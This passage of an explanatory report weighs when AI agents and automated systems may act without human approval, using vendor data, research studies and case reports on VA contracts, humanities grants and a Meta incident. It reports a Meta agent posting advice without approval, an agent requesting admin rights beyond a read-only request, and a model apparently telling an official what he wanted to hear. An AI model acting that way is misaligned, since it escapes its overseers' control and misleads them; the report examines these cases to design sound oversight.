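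The company compared the testers with auto mode, in which a separate AI system checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Auto mode stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so having both check every command would have stopped 943.

In these tests the danger was visible in the command, but a mistaken termination notice would contain no sign of the unrecorded telephone call. The 89% figure also doesn't count harmless commands that the system blocked by mistake.

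Records of real use support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that the company's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the harm.

In August 2026 the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. It published these figures to support that change, and they have the usual limits of a vendor's own data. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

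Users behave differently when Claude Code asks them to approve a plan, and they reject 39% of plans. People may look harder at a few large choices than at hundreds of small ones. That supports the advice in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* to ask for approval at the irreversible step and let routine steps run without it. However, a user may reject one plan over taste and still miss a dangerous step in the next.

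An automatic check can be more useful for access requests, where the relevant facts are often recorded. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the change because the role did not match the request.

### Suspending accounts without asking first

Granting access can usually wait, but during an attack the harm from delay may justify suspending an account at once. Microsoft's security product Defender has a feature called automatic attack disruption that does this without requiring anyone's approval first. It combines signals from emails, logins, devices and applications into a single incident, then identifies the accounts and devices that the attacker controls. It can disable an account completely or only block its use on protected devices.

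Microsoft says it maintains a confidence level of 99% or higher for these actions, meaning that at least 99% of the detector's detections are real attacks (its precision). At 99%, about two of every 200 suspensions would be mistakes. The earlier example of a suspected attack assumed the same 1% error rate and a cost of $2,000 per wrong suspension, so the two mistakes would cost $4,000. Having an analyst approve all 200 would have cost about $4 million, almost all of it from delay.

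The 99% figure comes from the vendor, Microsoft, which derives it from production data using machine-learning results, comparisons across its products and its experts' judgements about incidents. It is an average, and a company whose administrators often work at night from unfamiliar places could see more mistakes. Precision also doesn't count the attacks that the system fails to detect.

A company can't check the figure just by counting the accounts it restores. Microsoft reports that security staff usually re-enable an account after analysing the incident. They would do this for the victim of a real attack as well as for someone suspended by mistake. In one example, 44% of the suspended accounts were still disabled two weeks later. Microsoft took this as a sign that nobody needed them, but a backlog of unreviewed suspensions would produce the same result.

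Precision can vary between systems. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) covers a different detector. Customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of its alerts and judged 80.1% correct. Some false alarms came from harmless work by administrators that resembled an attack.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulates automatic containment using a language model's verdicts on 73 attacks. When the model was at least 80% confident that an alert was malicious, the system immediately isolated the account or device. It took 16 actions a day, two of them wrongful, including one against an engineer who was working during an incident. With a 95% threshold, it took 14 actions a day, of which 1.3 on average were wrongful.

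| System | Share wrong | Mistakes if it made 200 suspensions |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's attack disruption, by the vendor's figure | 1% or less | 2 or fewer |
| Security Copilot detector, graded by customers | 19.9% | 40 |
| Simulated containment, 80% threshold | 12.5% | 25 |
| Simulated containment, 95% threshold | 9.3% | 19 |

These systems do different jobs, and more false alarms are acceptable from a detector that only raises alerts than from one that suspends accounts. The simulation also ran for only two days, so its error rates are based on a few cases. Still, about 9% of its actions were wrong even when the model's reported confidence was at least 95%.

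In the simulation, automatic containment stopped 17 attacks after a median of 8.9 minutes, while a person who reviewed every alert stopped 32 after a median of 28.7 minutes. The automatic system needed six human reviews a day instead of 76, but the model classified some real attacks as harmless. A company could let the system suspend accounts immediately and still have a person check alerts before the system closes them.

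*OpenSec* (2026) tested four leading models on 40 simulated incidents each and also found that acting was easier for them than restraint. The models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they had trouble limiting their actions to the right targets.

An average error rate can also hide a large number of errors on a single day. On the evening of 18 April 2025, Microsoft's Entra login service began locking many accounts at once because it had flagged their passwords as stolen, according to the security company Field Effect. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* attributes this to a newly released tool that mistakenly rated legitimate users as high risk. The tool was separate from attack disruption, so the event is not evidence about the 99% figure. But two hundred wrong suspensions in one evening would overwhelm a help desk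 that could easily handle two a month, so a company should limit how many accounts any system can suspend before a person reviews the suspensions.

Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains that companies can exempt particular accounts, groups of devices and network addresses. Microsoft advises against this because it weakens protection. To turn attack disruption off completely, a customer must open a support case, after which it will receive alerts but no automatic actions.

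A setting that requires human approval may not cover every automated action. Defender has semi-automatic levels for groups of devices, at which staff must approve some or all repairs. According to Microsoft, attack disruption still acts without manual approval at these levels. A company that wants a person to decide has to exempt the devices or accounts from attack disruption.

The cost rule suggests that such exemptions should be rare. In the account example, the analyst was wrong half as often as the system, so having an analyst approve 200 suspensions would prevent only one of the two mistakes, at a cost of about $4 million. Waiting for an analyst is therefore cheaper only if a wrong suspension would cost more than that. Wrongly suspending the payroll clerk's account cost only $50,000, but wrongly suspending an account that keeps a chemical plant running might cost more than $4 million.

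For every other account, a person reviews the suspension afterwards. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* describes how the incident page labels each suspended user and how staff can restore the account with a click once they have investigated. A wrong suspension does more harm the longer it lasts, so a company should measure how long accounts wait for this review. It should also check whether its other software could undo a suspension. Some companies run a program that regularly re-enables every current employee's account, which could let an intruder back in during an attack.

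### What oversight costs

Reviews before or after an action take staff time. The figure of 70% to 75% of variable running costs, which Pan cited in The Business Times, comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*. The article gives this figure as typical of customer-service tasks in banking, rather than describing a particular bank's agent. Another 20% to 25% goes on tokens, the units of text for which AI providers charge. McKinsey gives no sample or method for this split, so it is closer to a consultancy's rule of thumb than to a measurement.

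The percentages also leave out fixed costs, such as computing infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. For coding agents, which use far more tokens, oversight could be a much smaller share of the total cost.

For agents that sign up new bank customers, McKinsey expects experts to review 10% to 20% of cases. If people reviewed 15% of the customer-service agent's cases, each review would cost about 20 times as much as the tokens for one case, and reviewing every case would multiply the variable costs by about five. This is only a rough guide to the cost of reserving every decision for humans, because the review rate and the costs come from different tasks.

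A high share doesn't mean that a company has too much oversight, because the share depends on how cheap the AI is. If the tokens for one conversation cost 10 cents, oversight would average about 32 cents per conversation. If oversight prevented one $1,000 mistake in every 1,000 conversations, it would save $1 per conversation, well above its cost. If it prevented one such mistake in every 10,000, it would save only 10 cents per conversation.

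Oversight can also make up most of an agent's running costs while the company still saves money overall. In an illustrative example from McKinsey, opening a bank account involves five to seven agents, supervised by two to four teams of people. The total cost per customer falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30.

Pan argues that banks need evidence of where reviewers catch serious problems and where they only add delay, but accepts that a bank may need a checkpoint for accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene. McKinsey suggests that a company that already keeps such records redesign the work so that fewer cases need a person. The manufacturer could require its staff to record every agreed change to a delivery date. The purchasing agent would then propose fewer mistaken terminations, and the manager would have the facts she needs to judge those it still proposes.

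## Case reports: cancelled contracts and grants, and an access error

Usage records give averages and rarely show how a particular bad decision came about. Reporters and a court have reconstructed two cases in detail, both from US government agencies where officials used language models to choose which contracts or grants to cancel. Press reports describe a third case, also involving people, in which an AI agent's advice led to an access error at Meta.

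### Contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and buys many services from private companies. In February 2025, an executive order gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, worked on the VA's review for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group created by the president that year. He wrote a tool to flag contracts and finished the first version on his second day. ProPublica (2025) obtained his code and the contracts it flagged, and interviewed him.

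The tool used a language model to extract details from each contract, such as its number and total value, and then to judge whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the department could cancel. In both steps the model received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA had already paid for. According to ProPublica, OpenAI's models can take more than 50 times as much text.

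The instructions exempted contracts that directly supported patient care and included some examples. They did not define which benefits were "core", when a consultant was "necessary" or what price was "reasonable", and they included no information about what a hospital needs to treat patients. The model flagged contracts for internet service because the internet is several steps removed from clinical care. It described another contract as essential to accurate medical records and billing, but still flagged it as an administrative service. It flagged more than 500 contracts on the ground that VA staff could do the work, although the department had a hiring freeze.

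The model also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. In some cases it read an outdated version of the contract, and in others it picked up an unrelated number. The correct values were in USASpending, a public database. Anyone who sorted the list by value would have seen the same figure about 1,100 times, for a total of more than $37 billion. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected these errors.

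The harm from overvaluing a contract depends on how the figure is used. If a manager reviews every contract above $1 million, the mistake only causes an unnecessary review. But if officials are looking for spending to cut, it makes the savings from cancelling a $35,000 contract look almost a thousand times larger.

One of the flagged contracts covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to reposition patients. The contract described the lifts as "critical safety devices for employees and patients". The extraction step returned "not found" for every field, so the model had no details about the contract. It still labelled the contract "munchable", "without evidence that it involves essential medical procedures or direct clinical support", on the assumption that the work was administrative. ProPublica lists this contract as flagged, but not among the contracts it found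 the VA had cancelled.

Nothing in the purchasing agent's data indicated the telephone call in the vendor example, but here the gap was visible in the tool's own output. A line of code that stopped whenever the fields were empty would have caught it, without any confidence score. Instead, the lack of evidence counted in favour of cancelling. Lavingia had revised the instructions after earlier runs, but ProPublica found that every clarification about past errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, not contracts it had flagged by mistake.

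### Who reviewed the VA's list

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. VA officials said they had cancelled nearly 600 contracts overall, and ProPublica found at least two dozen of those on the tool's list. One paid to maintain a gene sequencer used to develop cancer treatments, and another paid for blood analysis in a research project. On these figures, the VA had cancelled between 1% and 30% of the flagged contracts.

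The department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said that VA employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, review each decision several times before the department cancels or reduces a contract. He also said the VA would not cancel services to veterans, or work it cannot do itself, without a contingency plan. Lavingia said that no contract ended "without human review".

These statements may be true. Selecting 2,000 of 76,000 contracts for review is reasonable, as long as someone then reviews them. If each contract took one reviewer an hour, a dozen reviewers could have finished in about a month.

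There is little public evidence of what the reviewers did. Employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Some said that when DOGE picked out contracts earlier in 2025, staff had little time to defend them, in one case a few hours. An internal email limited each justification to 255 characters. The short deadlines and the character limit applied to requests made before Lavingia wrote his tool, so they show how the department had recently handled such objections, but not what happened to the contracts the tool flagged.

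The time limit was probably a bigger obstacle than the character limit. Describing the ceiling lifts as critical safety devices takes about 50 characters, so a nurse could have defended that contract in one sentence. Explaining why a hospital can't take over a service would need more space, because the answer depends on staff numbers, training and equipment costs. But even a one-sentence defence has to come from someone who knows what the contract is for, and the request has to reach that person before the deadline.

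The vendors had relevant facts too. After Lavingia published his code, several vendors sent him private messages asking how to keep their contracts or why they had lost them. Formal notice with reasons would have given them a more reliable way to correct a mistake than writing to a programmer. EU law requires such notice for sellers on online platforms.

The VA can sign a new contract to maintain a gene sequencer, but it can't recover the weeks of research lost if the machine breaks down first. Nobody outside the department can estimate how much harm of this kind occurred. Two senators asked the VA's inspector general to investigate, and ProPublica quotes their complaint that the department had not supplied "a complete and accurate list" of what it had cancelled. They said the list it shared in May 2025 was full of errors.

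### How officials selected humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US agency that funds research, books, archives and public programmes. In early April 2025, DOGE employees ended more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Much more is known about this case than about the VA's contracts, because the grantees sued and the court obtained emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. Judge McMahon (2026) describes the process step by step in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

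Outside experts, staff and a council normally assess an application before the agency's chair decides on it. The agency rarely terminated a grant. An official who had worked there for about twenty years could recall only a couple of terminations, and the examples he gave involved grantees who had broken the terms of their grants.

In January 2025, the president ordered agencies to stop funding work related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), among other subjects. NEH staff rated each existing grant's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or "not applicable". Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over. Neither had experience in government or in awarding grants.

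Fox wanted to find more grants to end among those that staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and stay under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term.

ChatGPT answered yes for a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses, because they offered insight into Jewish thought. It answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes. It also answered yes for a plan to digitise old medical books with movable flaps, because this promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

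The words "at all" made many false alarms likely. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 grants fit a clear definition of DEI, and that a loose question flags all 50 along with 30% of the rest. The list would then contain 335 grants, and 85% of them would be mistakes. A reviewer could still use the list to reduce the number of files to read by two-thirds, but cancelling every grant on it would include 285 that don't fit the definition.

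Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox looked at each grant's description, its size and the money still unpaid, but did not open the applications or the projects' websites. The missing facts were easy to find, because NEH had the applications and its reviewers' assessments on file and its staff knew many of the projects.

### The acting chairman's objection

NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that DOGE should let funding continue for any project whose explanation in the spreadsheet made clear that it had no DEI component, and added that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation.

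DOGE employees drafted the termination notices, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them from an address outside the agency's official channels. McDonald was later shown some of ChatGPT's explanations while under oath. He agreed that they did not identify any DEI component and said that one mischaracterised the grant.

A policy requiring "a human" to make the decision would not have prevented this, because two humans, Fox and Cavanaugh, made it. The person with the legal role and the better knowledge had no control over the outcome. A company that reserves a decision for humans therefore has to name who makes it and prevent anyone else from sending the notice. If any colleague can paste a purchasing manager's typed signature into an email, the signature is not evidence that the manager made the decision.

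Who decides also affects which losses count. A lawyer asked Cavanaugh whether he regretted that people might have lost important income. He said no, because reducing the federal deficit from $2 trillion to close to zero was more important, according to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026). The grants came to about 0.005% of that deficit. In terms of the cost rule, he gave the grantees' losses little or no weight, and a more accurate estimate of the chance of error would not have changed his answer.

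ChatGPT's errors may have made little difference to the number of grants cancelled. DOGE's lists of grants to cancel contained about 1,477 entries, and only about 40 grants from the previous administration survived. McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate", and DOGE also ended grants that nobody had marked as DEI. Even with a careful definition of DEI and a better model, DOGE would probably have cancelled many of the same grants under a different label.

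McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that the user wanted reasons to cancel, and supplied them. This is a plausible guess about the model's behaviour, but the judgment does not depend on it. Anyone can test whether a prompt has this effect by running it on cases where the right answer is clearly no and counting how often the output is yes.

### What the court decided

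On 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled for the grantees on three grounds. The terminations violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because officials had chosen which grants to end based on viewpoints they associated with the grants. The terminations also violated the Fifth Amendment right to equal protection, because officials had used characteristics such as race and sex as criteria. Finally, DOGE had no authority from Congress to end NEH grants.

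She wrote that officials wrongly classified many grants as DEI, but she did not rule that ChatGPT was too inaccurate for the task. For the legal question, it "did not matter whether the characterization was correct". Even if the model had identified every DEI project perfectly, DOGE would still have ended grants because of their viewpoint and without authority.

The government also argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. The judge rejected this, writing that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument", as quoted by WTOP. Her reasoning concerns constitutional duties, but it matches the rule that lawyers remain responsible for a filing whichever tool they used to draft it.

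Officials can make similar mistakes with simpler software. In a separate dispute over grants to the University of California, agencies searched applications for words such as "diversity". CalMatters' *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers' lawyers, one project that lost its funding was titled "Effects of Leaf Diversity on Aquatic Insect Colonizer Diversity". A language model would probably have avoided that error, but both methods let officials end a grant without finding out what it paid for.

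The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, told grantees in a notice on its website that the government had to comply with the ruling in the meantime and that they should file reinstatement papers by 13 July. In August, McMahon ordered the government to hold back 2.5% of the money in case the plaintiffs' lawyers win a fee.

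In November, the Supreme Court declined to hear the California dispute. Its refusal left in place an appeals court's finding that the terminations in that case, including those of NEH grants, probably violated the First Amendment, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*. The refusal did not decide the New York appeal, which is before a different court. A lawyer for the California researchers told CalMatters that other courts are "not technically bound by anything" but would find the result persuasive.

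### What a judgment could not restore

The New York ruling requires the government to withdraw the termination notices and treat them as having no legal effect. It does not require immediate payment, and NEH may still end a grant later on lawful, individual grounds. Veltman (2026) reported in *NEH announces $41M in new grants* that, eleven weeks after the judgment, it was still unclear when the money would arrive.

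By then more than 15 months had passed since the notices went out. A $60,000 grant required one professor to take a year's leave from her university, but DOGE ended the grant before it began. Another scholar lost a research fellowship because it depended on $30,000 from NEH. McMahon found that money alone could not make up for interrupted research, cancelled programmes and the effect on free expression.

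The lawsuit also shows why records matter. The government first gave the court 27 documents and called them the complete record. None of them mentioned ChatGPT, keyword searches or the criteria for choosing grants. After the court ordered a proper search, the government produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the method. If the plaintiffs had not pressed for them, the public explanation would have been a form letter saying that each grant no longer fitted the agency's "needs and priorities". A grantee could not have responded to that letter by pointing out that her project had nothing to do with DEI, because the letter did not mention DEI.

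### An access error at Meta

In March 2026, The Information reported a security incident at Meta, based on internal messages and an incident report. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval.

Someone then followed the advice, which was flawed. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, this exposed large amounts of company data for more than two hours to engineers who weren't authorised to see it. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its internal scale.

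The accounts differ on who was to blame. The Information's opening describes a "rogue" agent whose unapproved action led to the exposure, while ITPro's headline emphasizes the engineer's trust in the agent. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident*, a summary written by software, gives the length of the exposure as about two hours and suggests that the agent itself exposed the data. The two news reports are compatible, because the agent published advice without permission and a person made the change that exposed the data.

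Meta confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled". This is consistent with the reports, because employees can have access to a file without opening it, or open it without misusing it. But the statement is the company's own, and it covers only mishandling, not whether unauthorised staff could see the data.

The agent should have needed approval to post, but it posted without it. Whether approval would have helped depends on what the engineer knew. If he understood the system, he could have corrected the answer before anyone else saw it. If he had asked the agent because he did not know the answer, he might have approved the post, with the same result.

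The person who followed the advice was the last human in the process and had the power to stop, but didn't know that the change would open the data to other staff. The owner of the data could have told them, and a trial run in a test system might have shown it. Nik Kairinos, who runs a company that sells AI safety software, told ITPro that the agent "didn't need privileged access to cause a breach", only a human who trusted its output.

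For access decisions, restricting an agent's own permissions isn't enough. An agent that cannot change settings can still write instructions that an administrator carries out, just as a mistaken delivery report can lead a manager to end a contract. Requiring approval for the change itself is more reliable, whether a person or an agent proposes it. If any change that opens sensitive data to a new group needs the data owner's consent, the same check applies to changes based on bad advice from a colleague, a website or an agent.

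Such a gate would slow engineers down, since they change permissions all the time. A company could limit it to changes that affect many people or sensitive records, and use software to compare who had access before and after. A message such as "this change gives 4,000 more employees access to user data" would supply the missing fact.

Meta could cut off access quickly, but it could not take back what people had already read or copied. Good logs don't prevent this kind of error, but they make it easier to contain because they can show who opened which files.

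### The missing fact and the person who had it

The table compares the three cases on four points.

| | VA contracts | Humanities grants | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | What each service was for and whether staff could replace it | What each project was about | What the change would do to access |
| Who could supply it | Hospital staff, the vendor, or the rest of the contract | Grantees, NEH staff, or the applications | The data's owner |
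| How reversible | The VA can sign new contracts, but lost time is gone | A court cancelled the notices after 13 months | Access closed in about two hours, but not what people saw |
| Human step | Staff review, according to the VA | Two DOGE employees decided, against the acting chairman's advice | A person carried out the advice |

The facts about the contracts and grants were already written down, so they were much cheaper to find than the unrecorded telephone call in the vendor example. If hospital staff had spent 15 minutes on each of the 2,000 flagged VA contracts, at $60 an hour, the review would have cost $30,000, less than the value of the smallest contract that ProPublica mentions. The review would have been worthwhile even if it had saved only one useful contract of that size.

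More information would have helped more in some of these cases than in others. At Meta, the person making the change had no apparent reason to want the data exposed, so a clear warning would probably have been enough. At the VA, more information would have helped only if the reviewers were free to keep a contract once they learned what it did. For the humanities grants, McDonald told Fox that there was no justification for ending a grant whose explanation showed no DEI component, but the DOGE employees went ahead anyway. Reserving a decision for a human because the system lacks information assumes that the human wants that information and will act on it.

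These cases are better evidence of how such a process can fail than of how often it does. None gives an error rate, and reporters and courts look into decisions that have gone wrong, so an agency that used a similar tool carefully would attract little attention. ProPublica's half-dozen experts all called the VA script flawed, but they were judging its design, and the published examples do not show what share of the 2,000 flags were mistakes.

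The legal results also apply only partly to business. The First Amendment limits the government, so a manufacturer that drops a vendor for its opinions does not violate it, although contract or discrimination law might still protect the vendor. The ruling on authority is more relevant, since companies also restrict who may end a contract. A notice from an employee without that authority might still be valid, depending on the contract and local law.

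The incentives also differ. A manufacturer that cuts off the only supplier of a part will notice within days, when its own factory stops, whereas Fox and Cavanaugh bore none of the grantees' losses. The manufacturer also ends only about six contracts a year, so it has time to call each vendor. The VA was more like a company that has just merged with a rival and wants to cut several hundred small vendors in a month. A purchasing manager there, given a long list, a deadline and a savings target, would be under pressure to approve the list unchanged.

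## Applying the criteria to vendor, access and content decisions

A purchasing manager with a month to cut several hundred vendors has no time to work out which decisions an agent may make. The company has to settle this in advance for each type of action. It can do so by asking seven questions in a fixed order:

1. Does a law or a contract require a person to decide? If so, reserve the decision and go to question 7.
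2. What is the worst plausible harm, and who bears it? If it is smaller than the cost of a review, automate the decision, because a review would cost too much even if the agent were always wrong.
3. Can someone undo the action before it does harm? If so, and if someone will notice a mistake in time, automate it and check afterwards.
4. Does the agent have the facts that would settle the decision, and has anyone checked them? If not, hold the action and find them.
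5. Has anyone measured how often the agent is wrong about this kind of decision? If the rate is below the break-even rate from the cost rule, automate the decision. Otherwise reserve it.
6. What does waiting cost? If it costs more than a person's review would save, let the agent take the smallest step that stops the harm, and have a person decide the rest.
7. Is there a reviewer with the knowledge, the time and the power to refuse? If so, name that person. If not, keep the agent from taking the action until there is one.

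Serious harm from delay can outweigh concerns about missing facts and error rates, because an account under attack needs protection before anyone can resolve them. Legal duties still apply when a decision is urgent, such as a platform's duty to have a human decide whether to suspend a courier's account.

Contracts can require a person too, since many call for written notice from an authorised representative. If an agent emails the notice instead, the vendor may have the right to ignore it, and the manufacturer could end up paying two suppliers.

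Deciding which harms are "plausible" takes some judgement. Almost any action could end in disaster if enough else went wrong, so a company that counted every possibility would reserve every decision for humans. One workable test is whether a colleague who knows the work can describe, step by step, how the harm would happen.

### Nine decisions

The table applies the questions to three decisions of each kind. It assumes that no law or contract settles the matter first.

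| Decision | Worst plausible harm | Can someone undo it in time? | Decisive facts | Cost of waiting | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a vendor performance report | The manager acts on a misleading report | Yes, until someone relies on it | Delivery records and agreed changes | Low | Agent |
| Pause new orders | The factory stops and the vendor loses income | Only partly | Stock, a second supplier, minimum orders | Medium | Agent for up to two weeks if a second supplier is ready, otherwise the manager |
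| Send a termination notice | Both sides suffer large losses | Rarely | The contract, side agreements, an exit plan | Usually low | Purchasing manager |
| Grant time-limited read access under an existing role | The wrong person reads or copies files | Access yes, copying no | Whether the employee qualifies for the role | Lost working time | Agent, except for sensitive roles |
| Suspend a suspected account | An employee can't work | Mostly | Whether there is an attack | Very high | Agent, with an analyst's review afterwards |
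| Grant administrator rights | Someone takes over systems and deletes the logs | Not reliably | The need for the rights and the system owner's view | Usually low | System owner and a second person |
| Reformat an approved leaflet | A dose appears beside the wrong weight | Yes, before release | The approved text and tables | Low | Agent, if a comparison finds no change |
| Draft a clause explanation for a lawyer | The lawyer passes on a wrong reading | Yes, until the lawyer sends it | The full contract and its amendments | Low | Agent drafts, lawyer decides what to send |
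| Publish dosing advice | Patients take a harmful dose | No | Current label, patient groups, other medicines | Usually low | Pharmacist or doctor |

### Ending a vendor's contract

Commercial contracts commonly let a company end the agreement in two ways. A company that terminates for cause claims that the vendor broke the contract, and usually has to describe the breach in writing and give the vendor time to fix it, often 30 days. A company that terminates for convenience needs no reason, but it has to give notice and may owe a fee or payment for unfinished work.

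A mistaken termination for cause can be expensive. If the manager had agreed to later delivery dates, the vendor did not breach the contract, and the termination notice may itself be a breach. Some contracts, including those with the US government's standard clauses, limit the damage by treating such a mistake as a termination for convenience.

Giving the vendor time to remedy also helps bring out missing facts, because the vendor has a reason to produce the email that confirms the new dates. In the earlier example, a truthful answer was worth $40,000. If 30 more days of late parts cost $8,000, the manufacturer still gains $32,000 on average by waiting. A company that terminates for convenience alleges no breach, so the vendor has nothing to deny and may never mention the email. The company should therefore ask about the dates before terminating.

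The manager should approve the notice of breach as well as the termination. A breach notice doesn't end the contract by itself, but an unfounded one may lead a good vendor to look for other customers. The agent also should not terminate the contract automatically when the 30 days run out, because the vendor may have fixed the problem.

US bank regulators recommend similar terms. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, issued jointly with two other agencies in June 2023, describes an effective contract as one that defines default, allows the vendor to remedy it and sets out the circumstances for termination. Before ending a relationship, a bank typically considers who could take over the work, how long the change would take, what it would cost and how it would affect customers. It also considers the vendor's connections to the bank's systems and the data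 the vendor holds. An agent that sees only a database of delivery dates lacks this information, which is most of what the decision depends on.

The guidance isn't legally binding and covers only banks. It makes management responsible for ending arrangements that no longer meet expectations, but it doesn't address whether software may make that decision.

In September 2026, four agencies proposed replacing the 2023 guidance on third-party risk management. They later extended the comment deadline to 16 December (Newsroom America, *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, 2026). The 2023 guidance calls for closer oversight of vendors that support "critical activities", which the agencies now think put too much weight on the type of activity. National Law Review's *New Proposed Risk Management Guidance* reports that banks struggled to tell which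 of the many considerations applied to the company that processes their accounts and which to the one that maintains their buildings. A manufacturer that reserved "all vendor decisions" for humans would have the same trouble.

National Law Review's *Banking Agencies Propose to Replace the 2023 Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* explains that, under the proposal, a third-party relationship needs closer oversight only if a disruption could cause serious harm and there is a "material likelihood" that it will. Because the test requires both conditions, it can miss rare but very large losses. The 2023 guidance remains in effect until the agencies adopt a final version.

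The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act or DORA, requires European financial firms to have an exit strategy for technology services that support critical or important functions. The strategy must allow for the vendor's failure, a decline in its service and the end of the contract, according to the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman. A commercial template, Orbiq's *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026), lists as conditions for a proper exit that the firm's business continues without disruption, that it still complies with regulations, and that the continuity and quality of its services do not suffer.

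The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) requires each firm's policy to assign responsibility for approving and managing these contracts, and to identify the role or senior manager who monitors them. The firm's management body must review the policy at least once a year.

Companies outside finance, such as manufacturers, can also use exit plans. A manufacturer that wrongly terminates a supplier may lose a few days of production if it has already tried out a second one, but its factory could stop for months if it hasn't. An agent can easily check whether a plan exists and when someone last tested it, and hold the termination notice if there is no plan or the last test is too old.

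Whether the agent may pause orders also depends on whether a second supplier is ready. The agent has to know whether the contract commits the manufacturer to a minimum monthly order, because a pause could breach that commitment.

### Granting and removing access

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies must use and many companies follow voluntarily. Its account management control requires an organisation to name who approves new accounts, set conditions for joining each role and review accounts regularly. Its least privilege control limits users, and software acting for them, to the access their tasks require. Its separation of duties control divides sensitive work between people so that no one can misuse it alone.

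Because of these controls, an agent can grant read access under an existing role. Whoever defined the payroll role has already decided what payroll staff may read, so the agent only has to check that the employee works in payroll. An expiry date limits the damage from a mistake, and NIST includes an option for disabling temporary accounts automatically. But someone who wrongly receives access for 30 days can copy every file on the first day, so the owner of the data should decide who gets roles that open medical records or merger plans.

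Administrator rights are different because the holder may be able to change other people's access and delete the logs of those changes, so a later check might find nothing. NIST's catalogue includes dual authorisation, in which two people must approve a sensitive action. An agent that can grant administrator rights could also grant them to the account it runs under, so the company should withhold that power and have separate software make the change once both people have approved it.

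*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a proposed framework for evaluating agents, gives a similar example. An access agent may draft a change to someone's permissions, but the change reaches the identity system only after it passes role and policy checks. These checks can establish that an engineer is eligible for administrator rights, but not that the engineer needs them this week, so the system's owner still has to decide.

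A system's owner may be asleep during an overnight outage, so a company can set up an emergency account that an on-call engineer can open. Opening it raises an alarm, and access expires after a few hours. The owner decides in advance who may use the account and for what, and reviews each use the next day.

Delay does the most harm when the decision is whether to suspend a suspected account. The agent should take the smallest step that stops an intruder, such as ending open sessions and blocking new logins, and leave the account's files and settings alone. An analyst should decide whether to restore the account, because a mistaken restoration would let a real intruder back in. A person should also decide whether to remove an employee's access permanently, and in Europe the law may require this.

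### Releasing medical and legal text

Reformatting an approved leaflet is usually harmless, but if a table breaks across two pages, the dose for a 40-kilogram patient can end up under the heading for 20 kilograms without any word changing. Software can check every sentence, and the row and column headings for every table cell, against the approved version. If nothing has changed, the pharmacist's earlier approval still applies. Otherwise the leaflet goes back to the pharmacist, even if the only change is a corrected spelling.

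The agent can write the clause explanation freely because it does no harm as a draft, as long as the agent has the whole contract, including amendments, and shows the original wording beside its explanation. If the company later sends these explanations directly to clients, they may count as legal advice, and the company has to ask the seven questions again.

A pharmacist or doctor needs to approve dosing advice before it is published, whether it is general information or addressed to one patient. Waiting for approval normally does little harm. But if a published dose turns out to be wrong, readers may be following it while the pharmacist is away. The agent could then take the page down without asking, but not publish a new dose. It should replace the page with a link to the official label, since some readers will urgently need the information.

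### How AWS divides agents' actions

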